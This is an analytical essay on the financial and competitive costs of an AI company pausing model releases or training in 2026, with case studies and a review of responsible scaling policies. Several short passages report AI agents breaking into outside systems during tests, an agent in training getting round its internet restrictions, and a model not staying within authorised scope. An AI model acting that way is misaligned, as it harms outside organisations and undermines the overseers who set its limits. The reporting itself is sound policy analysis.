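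People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date and the result may well be different now, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measurements of finished work to a company's impression of its own speed.

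Whether lost research time compounds also depends on the kind of pause. A company that delays a release can still use the finished model for its own research, which may hardly slow down. A company loses that help if it stops training or decides the new model is too dangerous for its own staff to use. The company with the doubtful model may be in this position, because a model that acts outside its instructions could also do damage inside the company.

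### Staff and investors

A pause saves little on pay, since the company will need its researchers when it starts again. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 5% left, it would lose about 265 people, and the effect would depend heavily on whether they included the few who know how to train its largest models. Those people would take their experience to a rival, strengthening the rival as well as weakening the company.

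Researchers can still work during a pause. In a message reproduced by Hindustan Times, Amodei wrote on the day Anthropic listed its shares that its staff would have to spend more of their effort on "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe. Some researchers joined Anthropic because of its caution, and they might be more likely to leave if it released a model they thought dangerous. But much of the researchers' pay is in shares, so a fall in the share price would reduce it even for those who favor caution.

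Investors can react strongly to news about growth. Before Anthropic's listing, some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details at an investor event, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). By the first day of trading, the value was back at about $2 trillion. A company that announced a pause could expect a similar fall, although these swings had nothing to do with one.

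A lower valuation hurts the company mainly when it needs to raise money. To raise $80 billion, it would have to sell 4% of itself at a valuation of $2 trillion, or 5.3% at $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders would lose an extra 1.3 percentage points of ownership, which is unwelcome but not ruinous. A company that has just raised a large sum can wait for its valuation to recover.

Borrowing could become harder as well. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the grade that many cautious investors require, and Mowshowitz reports that its junior debt yields about 8.5%. An extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of new debt would cost the company $100 million a year, far less than the sales it could lose by pausing. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to finance new data centres at all.

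### One quarter of a pause

A simple calculation combines these costs. Suppose a company like Anthropic has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, 80% of it from recent models, and that its revenue would grow by 47% in the next quarter without a pause. Suppose also that when it announces a pause and releases nothing new, growth stops and some of the customers who use its recent models leave at once.

| $ billion | A quarter of that business leaves | Half leaves |
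| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue before the pause | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Business that leaves | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| **Revenue during the pause** | **13.6** | **10.2** |
| Contracted payments | −17.7 | −17.7 |
| Other costs | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| **Cash used in the quarter** | **9.8** | **13.2** |

The contracted payments are a quarter of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. The other costs are Anthropic's third-quarter costs, excluding compute and the donation charge. They include some share-based pay, which uses no cash. The calculation assumes Anthropic buys no compute beyond its contracts.

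The company also forgoes $8 billion of growth, because without the pause its revenue would have been $25 billion. The total shortfall is therefore $11.4 billion in the milder case and $14.8 billion in the worse one. The growth figure is the least certain part. With growth of only 20%, the company would forgo $3.4 billion instead.

Anthropic could easily pay for this. After the share sale and the private placement, it had about $237 billion before fees, counting only the $79.4 billion of the public sale that went to the company. The banks that managed the sale also had an option to buy up to $12.2 billion more in shares, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

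If the lost customers never returned, growth never resumed, and the contracted payments rose to $29 billion a quarter from October 2027, the $237 billion would still last more than three years in the milder case and just under three in the worse one. Even if all revenue stopped on the first day, it would last about two years.

The company's competitive position would suffer much sooner. A rival that began the quarter with the same $17 billion of revenue and grew by 47% would have $25 billion, while the paused company would have $13.6 billion, or 54% as much. If the pause then ended and both companies grew at the same rate, that ratio would not change. To catch up within a year, the paused company would have to grow by 71% a quarter while its rival continued at 47%. In the meantime, the rival would have nearly twice as much revenue to spend on compute and staff.

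A company with large cash reserves can survive a pause of a year or more but still lose its place among the leading developers in the first three months. The reserves can cover its expenses, but they help it win back customers and make up lost time only if it can use them to progress faster than its rivals.

### What would soften the loss

A company that stops training can use the idle compute to serve customers, if demand exceeds what it could otherwise supply, as it does at Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic moved $1 billion of compute, about a tenth of its third-quarter compute bill, from training to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brought in $6.80 in sales. If the moved compute earned only half that, Anthropic would gain $3.4 billion in sales, which equals the loss in the milder case above.

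Halting a training run might therefore pay for itself for a few months, but only while customers want more use of the existing models than the company can supply. That demand will fall as the models age. Delaying a finished model doesn't bring this gain, because the training is over and the extra testing needs compute.

The loss would also be smaller if rivals paused at the same time. Customers would have no better model to move to, so the company might keep the $3.4 billion or $6.8 billion of business that would otherwise leave. It could also keep some of its growth, since businesses are still finding new uses for models they already have. But every serious rival would have to take part. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so they could catch up during a long pause by the leading companies unless their developers paused too.

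A large lead would help a company that pauses alone. If it were six months ahead, it could pause for three months and still be first, provided its rivals did not speed up. A lead that outsiders cannot see may also help, because a company that has finished a better model than the one it sells can stop training for a while and release the better model when a rival catches up.

Few companies are likely to have a lead long enough for the pauses some people have in mind. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Anthropic has enough money to pause alone for a year, and perhaps for two, but a typical lead of seven weeks would cover less than a seventh of the first year.

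## What happened to AI companies that held back in 2026?

Several AI companies held back a model, a use or part of their training in 2026. None stopped everything, and no halt to a release or to training had lasted close to the year or two that Amodei had in mind. The table lists only decisions that companies made for themselves, so it excludes the model that the US government forced Anthropic to take off the market in June.

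| Company and date | What it held back | What rivals did | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, from February | Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement | The Pentagon moved most of its AI work elsewhere, but total revenue soared |
| Anthropic, April to June | Public sale of Claude Mythos Preview, for about two months | OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 | Anthropic passed OpenAI in reported revenue |
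| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic took the lead with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, September | Most work with its most capable models, for an unclear period | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | Too early to see in sales |
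| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol but stayed behind |
| Meta, by September | A Muse model, for an unclear period | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models | Advertising revenue hides any effect |

### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

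OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's order. OpenAI accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the contract contained safeguards against the uses Anthropic had refused. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg. Because competitors replaced much of Anthropic's work, how much harm its refusal averted depends largely on how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

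The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would follow the government's lead. Anthropic told a court in March that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year, and it still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Yet its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter.

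Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. But a weekend's downloads are weak evidence of lasting sales, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

The case is a poor test of competition because the Pentagon tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers, whereas an ordinary customer who dislikes a company's terms can only take its own business away. If Anthropic had lost those billions, the loss would have been due more to the government's retaliation than to competition from OpenAI.

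### Selling a model to a few customers

*Grounded*, by aicentral, describes how, from April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the restriction gave defenders time to fix them. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying design with safety filters and was open to everyone.

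The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) reports that by late May Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation and reported revenue, with sales running at $47 billion a year.

Anthropic's second quarter is good evidence that a company can withhold its best model for two months and keep growing, but it doesn't show that withholding the model was free. Although Anthropic reported its best quarter ever, it gave up about $760 million if its revenue would otherwise have grown by 160%.

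Because compute was scarce, Anthropic probably lost little revenue by restricting Mythos. It could serve more users of its Opus models, which stayed on sale, with the compute that Mythos customers would have used.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused some training in August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. In September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Anthropic's summer pause came after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic also stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

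Neither company visibly lost sales because of these pauses. GPT-6 Astra already existed when OpenAI paused in August, so OpenAI could still release it on September 3. Damodaran lists OpenAI's gains in market share among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, which suggests that OpenAI was winning customers while some of its training was paused.

That is what one would expect if a halt in training reduces sales only months later. Any lost sales will be of models due in the winter of 2026–27, and outsiders will struggle to measure the loss without knowing when those models would otherwise have been ready.

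These pauses also protected the companies. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its own systems, so even one that cared only about profit might pause to find the fault. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence than the refusal of the Pentagon's terms that a company is willing to make a sacrifice.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

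OpenAI is the closest real counterpart to the company with the doubtful model. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. But OpenAI still had other models to sell, since it kept GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on September 22, six days before the news of the shelving. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their test results, gave the model 58 points late that month. GPT-6 Astra had shared first place with 53 points a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released the 6.2 versions of Astra and Sol.

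OpenAI therefore lost first place before it withheld anything customers were expecting that month. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably kept OpenAI behind for longer by removing its next chance to catch up. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s record breaking $90 billion IPO is already oversubscribed several times over* (2026), up from an average of $68 billion in the third quarter. Some of that increase may be business that GPT-6.1 Astra would have won, but Opus 5.5 would have attracted new customers anyway.

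Meta's delay of its Muse model is even less informative. When Mark Zuckerberg spoke about the delay in September, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a late model hardly affects its income. Usage figures for its AI assistant before and after the delay would be more useful.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Companies that choose when to hold back will tend to do it when they have little to lose, so voluntary cases may understate how much companies lose by holding back. The government's order in June removed the choice of timing.

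On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which reportedly prompted the ban.

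Mythos 5 returned first, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 then became available worldwide again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

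Almost the whole suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, and a rough calculation suggests the loss was too small to stand out against that growth. Anthropic was selling about $150 million a day. Analysts at the payments company Ramp later found that Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of business spending on Anthropic's products, the Ukrainian news site 24tv reports. If Fable 5 had reached that share immediately, 18 days without it would have put about $300 million of sales at risk, or 2.6% of the quarter's revenue. Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token, so if all the affected customers used it instead, and used the same number of tokens, the loss was closer to $150 million.

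Forecasters expected little lasting damage to sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's estimates before and after the order:

| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the order | After the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual rate of revenue, May 2027 | $93bn | $93bn |
| Chance of a share listing by May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
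| Low estimate of market value 90 days after listing | $750bn | $627bn |

FutureSearch thought there was a 10% chance that Anthropic's value would fall below the low estimate. It worried less about lost sales than about the government's newly demonstrated power to switch off the company's best product. After the government lifted the order, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. A contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its listing fell by 3.7% after the shutdown order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, but the market was small, with only $8.6 million of bets outstanding.

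The suspension is cleaner evidence than a voluntary pause because Anthropic did not choose the date, but it shows the effect of withdrawing one new product, not of leaving the market. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. FutureSearch points out that the fast-growing Claude Code ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover.

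The suspension may have continued to hurt Anthropic after it ended. According to 24tv, businesses adopted Fable 5 more slowly than Anthropic's earlier flagship models, even after its return. They may have feared that the government would switch it off again, but price may also have deterred them, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much cheaper to use. If fear of another ban mattered, foreign customers should have adopted Fable 5 more slowly than American ones, because the order was aimed at foreign customers. Grandhi reports that Anthropic bills 72% of its revenue in the United States, so caution abroad would have had a limited effect on total revenue.

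### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The Fable suspension cannot directly explain the drop, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days of the second quarter and nearly all of the third. The summer's training pauses cannot directly explain it either, because they would have affected later models.

The one-quarter slowdown may also need no special explanation, because Anthropic's growth seems to come in bursts. Its revenue for 2025 implies that it grew by only about 50% in the last quarter of that year, before growing by 132% in the next.

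In dollars, the slowdown was modest. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a difference of $1.4 billion. Two known causes could cover most of this:

- Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took away about $600 million, Nolan reports.
- The customers that Anthropic cut off in August had supplied $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion since January. If they spent all of it by the end of July, losing them for two months cost about $500 million to $700 million.

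Both figures could overstate the damage. Lower prices may have increased usage, and Anthropic could sell the freed compute to other customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) notes that the company has not told investors how much of this business it will lose to stricter enforcement. Anyone who expected revenue to grow by 144% again would see an $11 billion gap, and these two causes would explain little of it.

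The second item is only partly restraint, because stopping other developers from distilling Claude protected Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The Financial Times, as cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, attributed the 5–7% of revenue to this distillation.

Other explanations have no figures attached:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
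| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models | Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | GPT-6 Astra, the rival that impressed users, arrived only in September |
| Season | Some say businesses use less AI in summer | Revenue grew by 76% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Customers' own tools | Meta and Microsoft used more of theirs | No customer supplies over 10% of revenue |
| Saturation | Demand may be nearing its limit | Sales were still growing in October |
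| Data retention on Fable 5 | Anthropic admits the rule has costs | Nobody has published the lost sales |

Mowshowitz gives the first, second and last of these explanations, and Understanding AI raises the fourth as a possibility. They can all be partly true. For example, weak models would make customers more willing to use their own tools, and a strong rival makes customers more likely to leave over any inconvenience in Anthropic's terms.

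Anthropic's revenue growth slowed mostly after July. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in late May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month, then to $81 billion over the next three months, or less than 8% a month. Growth would have to return to about 17% a month to reach the $110 billion that Anthropic reportedly told investors to expect by the end of the year. The weeks without Fable 5 fell within the period of faster growth, while the cut-off of rule-breaking customers and OpenAI's new offer on data came during the slower period.

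### A safeguard that a rival undercut

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This work would mainly protect outsiders from misuse. Customers with confidential data had reason to dislike the rule, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

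In August, OpenAI offered customers zero data retention. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic relaxed its retention rule on November 23, letting business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Of the year's cases, this one best fits the claim that competition limits unilateral restraint. One company accepted a drawback to protect strangers, a rival offered customers a way to avoid it, and the first company softened its policy four days after its shares began trading. It had more cash than ever and could easily have afforded to lose some customers, but it may have been less willing to lose ground to OpenAI.

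The order of events does not prove that OpenAI's offer caused the change, because Anthropic also had time to develop a better method. If Anthropic can still examine the data when it suspects an attack, it may have kept most of the protection at a lower cost, as it did when it made its classifiers cheaper to run. If it can't, it has given up some safety to win customers.

### Weighing the cases

The Pentagon dispute shows that a rival can quickly take the business a company refuses. It does not support the broader claim that the company then loses its market position, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI within months. The Mythos restriction is also evidence against a strong version of that claim, though Anthropic was selling other models and had more demand than it could serve.

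GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence for the claim, because OpenAI had already fallen behind before it held the model back and stayed behind while doing so. The training pauses are too recent to support either side, and Meta's delay provides almost no evidence. None of these cases tests what would happen if a company withheld its main products for a year while rivals had spare compute.

Company records could separate the explanations better than quarterly totals can:

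- Weekly revenue for each model would show whether customers left after a restriction, a price change or a rival's release.
- Sales staff's notes on lost contracts would show how often customers objected to data retention rather than price or quality.
- Records of unmet demand would show how many sales Anthropic lost because it had too little compute.
- Training schedules from before the pauses would show whether later models arrived late.

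The November change offers an unusually good test of whether the retention rule was holding back Fable's sales. Anthropic could compare sales to banks, hospitals and law firms with sales to customers that worry less about confidential data. If the rule was holding sales back, Fable's share of spending should rise faster in the first group after November 23. Fable 5.2 came out two weeks earlier, which complicates a simple before-and-after comparison, but both groups could buy it.

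## Why do companies that are legally free to stop make stopping depend on rivals?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, almost regardless of what other companies did. By 2026 its firmest promises to delay a model applied only if it was clearly ahead or if its competitors were also being careful. No law required this change, and outside shareholders had little power to demand it. Either competition left the company no better option, or its leaders chose to make its conduct depend on what its rivals did.

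### Who could force Anthropic to release a model?

Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the trust that elects most of the directors has trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so they can elect the other directors and would win an ordinary vote even against an investor who bought every other voting share. Mowshowitz notes that this share keeps its 50.1% even if the company issues more ordinary shares, and that Google and Amazon receive nonvoting shares.

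Restraint at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so the trust might be unable to impose a pause that founders and employees both opposed. Outside shareholders could not make the founders end a pause. They could sell their shares and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money, but the company already has enough cash to wait.

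### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. It promised to stop training or delay a release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to take the required precautions. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

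In the policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", during which customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic therefore thought it could prepare for the cost of pausing. But the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the promise would last only as long as the board supported it.

Anthropic first weakened its safety commitment to account for rivals in October 2024, more than a year before the change that made headlines. It added a footnote that allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the summary of its May 2025 policy, Anthropic still described a public commitment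 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said of the industry-wide recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

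Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

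The new policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
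| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The company with the doubtful model could easily be in such a race, because its rival is only weeks behind and may have tested less thoroughly.

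The first two conditions will also be hard to meet. Leaders hold first place for a median of seven weeks, so they seldom have clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. The second condition becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. If each has an independent 80% chance of making a convincing safety argument, all five of five competitors will succeed about 33% of the time, and all ten of ten about 11%.

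In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which leaves the decision open. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, excludes steady overall progress from its definition of dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. This could postpone the point at which the promises in the table apply. But Anthropic warned in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of accelerated progress, which suggests that point may be close.

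### The offer to pause together

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They wrote that this would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. The companies would also have to check on one another, although a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

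Favaro and Clark accept that one company could pause immediately, but they object that this would mostly change which company was ahead, without giving society a way to decide what to do next. This objection concerns whether a solitary pause would achieve anything, and it leaves open whether Anthropic could afford one.

The idea of a joint slowdown soon gained support across the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. The signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

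Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian governments.

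Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and OpenAI promised to follow. Evaluators could provide some of the verification that the June offer requires, though they do not slow anyone down by themselves. Anthropic's unilateral step therefore makes a joint pause more feasible.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

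Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values pausing together at 8, racing together at 4, racing alone at 10, and pausing alone at 1. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a company sure that its rival will pause has a reason to race.

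If racing while the other pauses is worth only 6, perhaps because it is still dangerous, each company prefers to pause if the other does. Anthropic's June offer makes the most sense in this second case, where each company mainly needs proof that the others have stopped.

Fast detection could also help in the first case, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that broke the pause would get 10 only until its rival noticed and resumed racing. Both would then get 4.

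### Do Anthropic's statements agree?

The 2023 policy and version 3.0 differ, and Anthropic openly called the new approach a change. Its main statements from February to October 2026 are largely consistent. Anthropic would take some precautions alone but would make an industry-wide standard or a general slowdown depend on others. It warned investors in its prospectus that caution could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals.

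Amodei's listing-day pledge to wait until he is confident that a model is safe fits this pattern less easily, because the message that Hindustan Times reproduced contains no exception for a careless rival.

Suppose Anthropic thinks its new model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, while a rival's similar model, due next month, carries a 3% chance. Under the current policy, Anthropic weighs a model's risks against its benefits to the world, so it could argue that releasing the model would do more good than harm because customers would otherwise use the rival's more dangerous one. Under the listing-day pledge, Anthropic should wait, because it is hard to be confident that a model with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe is safe.

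Both statements could be sincere if Amodei expects Anthropic's precautions to keep up with its models, so that the conflict never arises. They could also be consistent if "confidence" allows for a substantial remaining risk. If they did conflict, the policy would probably be the better guide to Anthropic's conduct, because it assigns these decisions to named people, while the pledge has no definitions or procedure.

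### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a similar exception. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

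In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote a broader condition into its Frontier Safety Framework, under which whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little for society unless every relevant developer adopted them.

OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the careless developer limits how far its standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI and two other companies have safeguards rated 10, and a fourth company's are rated 4. OpenAI could drop to just above 4 if the overall risk did not rise. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such minimum. Under either policy, the least careful company can lower the standards of the others, which is what Anthropic says would happen if a careful developer dropped out. These clauses could contribute to the problem they are meant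 to address.

All three companies had written exceptions for rivals' conduct by April 2025, so Anthropic's later change was less of a break with the industry than it seemed. Companies might write similar clauses because they face the same market pressure or because they want the same excuse, so the similarity doesn't show whether the exceptions were necessary.

### The case that competition is a real constraint

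Anthropic's "cannot" is easier to defend as a claim about its position in the industry than as a claim about its finances. A company that can afford a long pause may still lose its place among the leading developers. If that happened to Anthropic, it would have less influence over safety standards and less access to the most capable models for its own research.

A conditional promise may also do more to slow the industry than an unconditional one. If Anthropic promised to stop at a certain point whatever happened, its rivals could plan to overtake it there. But they can't get it to stop without stopping too if it promises to stop only when they do. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example likewise slowed down only for a rival that would slow down in response.

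Admitting the limits of a promise can also be more useful than making one the company expects to break. A government that believes companies will stop by themselves may see no need to regulate them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the loss of firm limits but thinks that openly abandoning a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a mixed assessment of the policy update. GovAI at first disliked the update because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after a closer look because the company now has to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. But outsiders still have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of itself, and GovAI worries that other developers will use the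 change as an excuse.

### The case that competition is an excuse

Anthropic helped to create the constraint it describes. In 2023 it promised to arrange its finances so that it could pause, but it has since signed at least $417 billion of contracts that it must honour even during a pause. Its need for growth therefore comes partly from its own commitments, not only from the market.

The founders also have more freedom than most executives, since they have the votes and the money to delay a model. When people in that position say they cannot stop alone, they may mean that they value staying ahead more than preventing the harm they expect a solitary pause to avert. That may be a reasonable judgement, but it is still a choice. Amodei (2026) himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it.

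Under these conditions, Anthropic itself also decides whether it has a significant lead, whether competitors' protections are strong and whether the evidence is clear. Managers under pressure to release a model will find it easier to conclude that a competitor is close behind. The original rule depended mainly on whether Anthropic's own precautions were ready, which the company could judge without guessing at other companies' secrets.

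In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A general slowdown could protect a leading company's position, so the company might support one for commercial reasons as well as for safety. But being ahead also gives Anthropic more room to slow down alone, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy.

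### A joint pause and competition law

Each company would lose much less of its market position in a joint pause than by pausing alone, since customers could not switch to a rival's newer model. Verification would reduce the risk further by showing that no rival was secretly moving ahead. But an agreement among competitors to delay their products resembles an agreement to limit output, which the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, generally forbids. The companies could say that they were protecting the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), when engineers claimed that their ban on competitive bidding protected safety. Amodei accepted in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging"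 and would need government support. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. Amodei has since proposed principles for such legislation. One of them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit intended to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

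### How to tell the two apart

A company will say much the same things whether competition constrains it or gives it an excuse, but its decisions and internal records should differ between the two cases.

| Evidence | If competition is mainly a constraint | If competition is mainly an excuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delays when the company is well ahead | Longer than when rivals are close | About the same |
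| New compute contracts | It pays extra for the right to pause | It accepts fixed payments to get the lowest price |
| Deciding whether rivals are careful | It lets outsiders decide | Its managers decide |
| Laws that would bind every developer | It supports strict rules that would delay its own models | It supports rules that would change little |
| Records of past decisions | Staff estimated the effect of a pause before the company rejected it | The argument about rivals appeared after the decision |

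The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic restricted Mythos while it had an unusually capable model, which fits the first reading, although the shortage of compute meant it gave up little by doing so. Its largest compute contracts fit the second reading better. Suppose Amazon would have let Anthropic suspend payments for six months in return for a 3% higher price on the $110 billion contract. That right would have cost $3.3 billion, about as much as Anthropic could lose in three months if a quarter of the business from its recent models left during a pause. Whether Anthropic asked for such terms would be better evidence of its plans than another essay on pacing.

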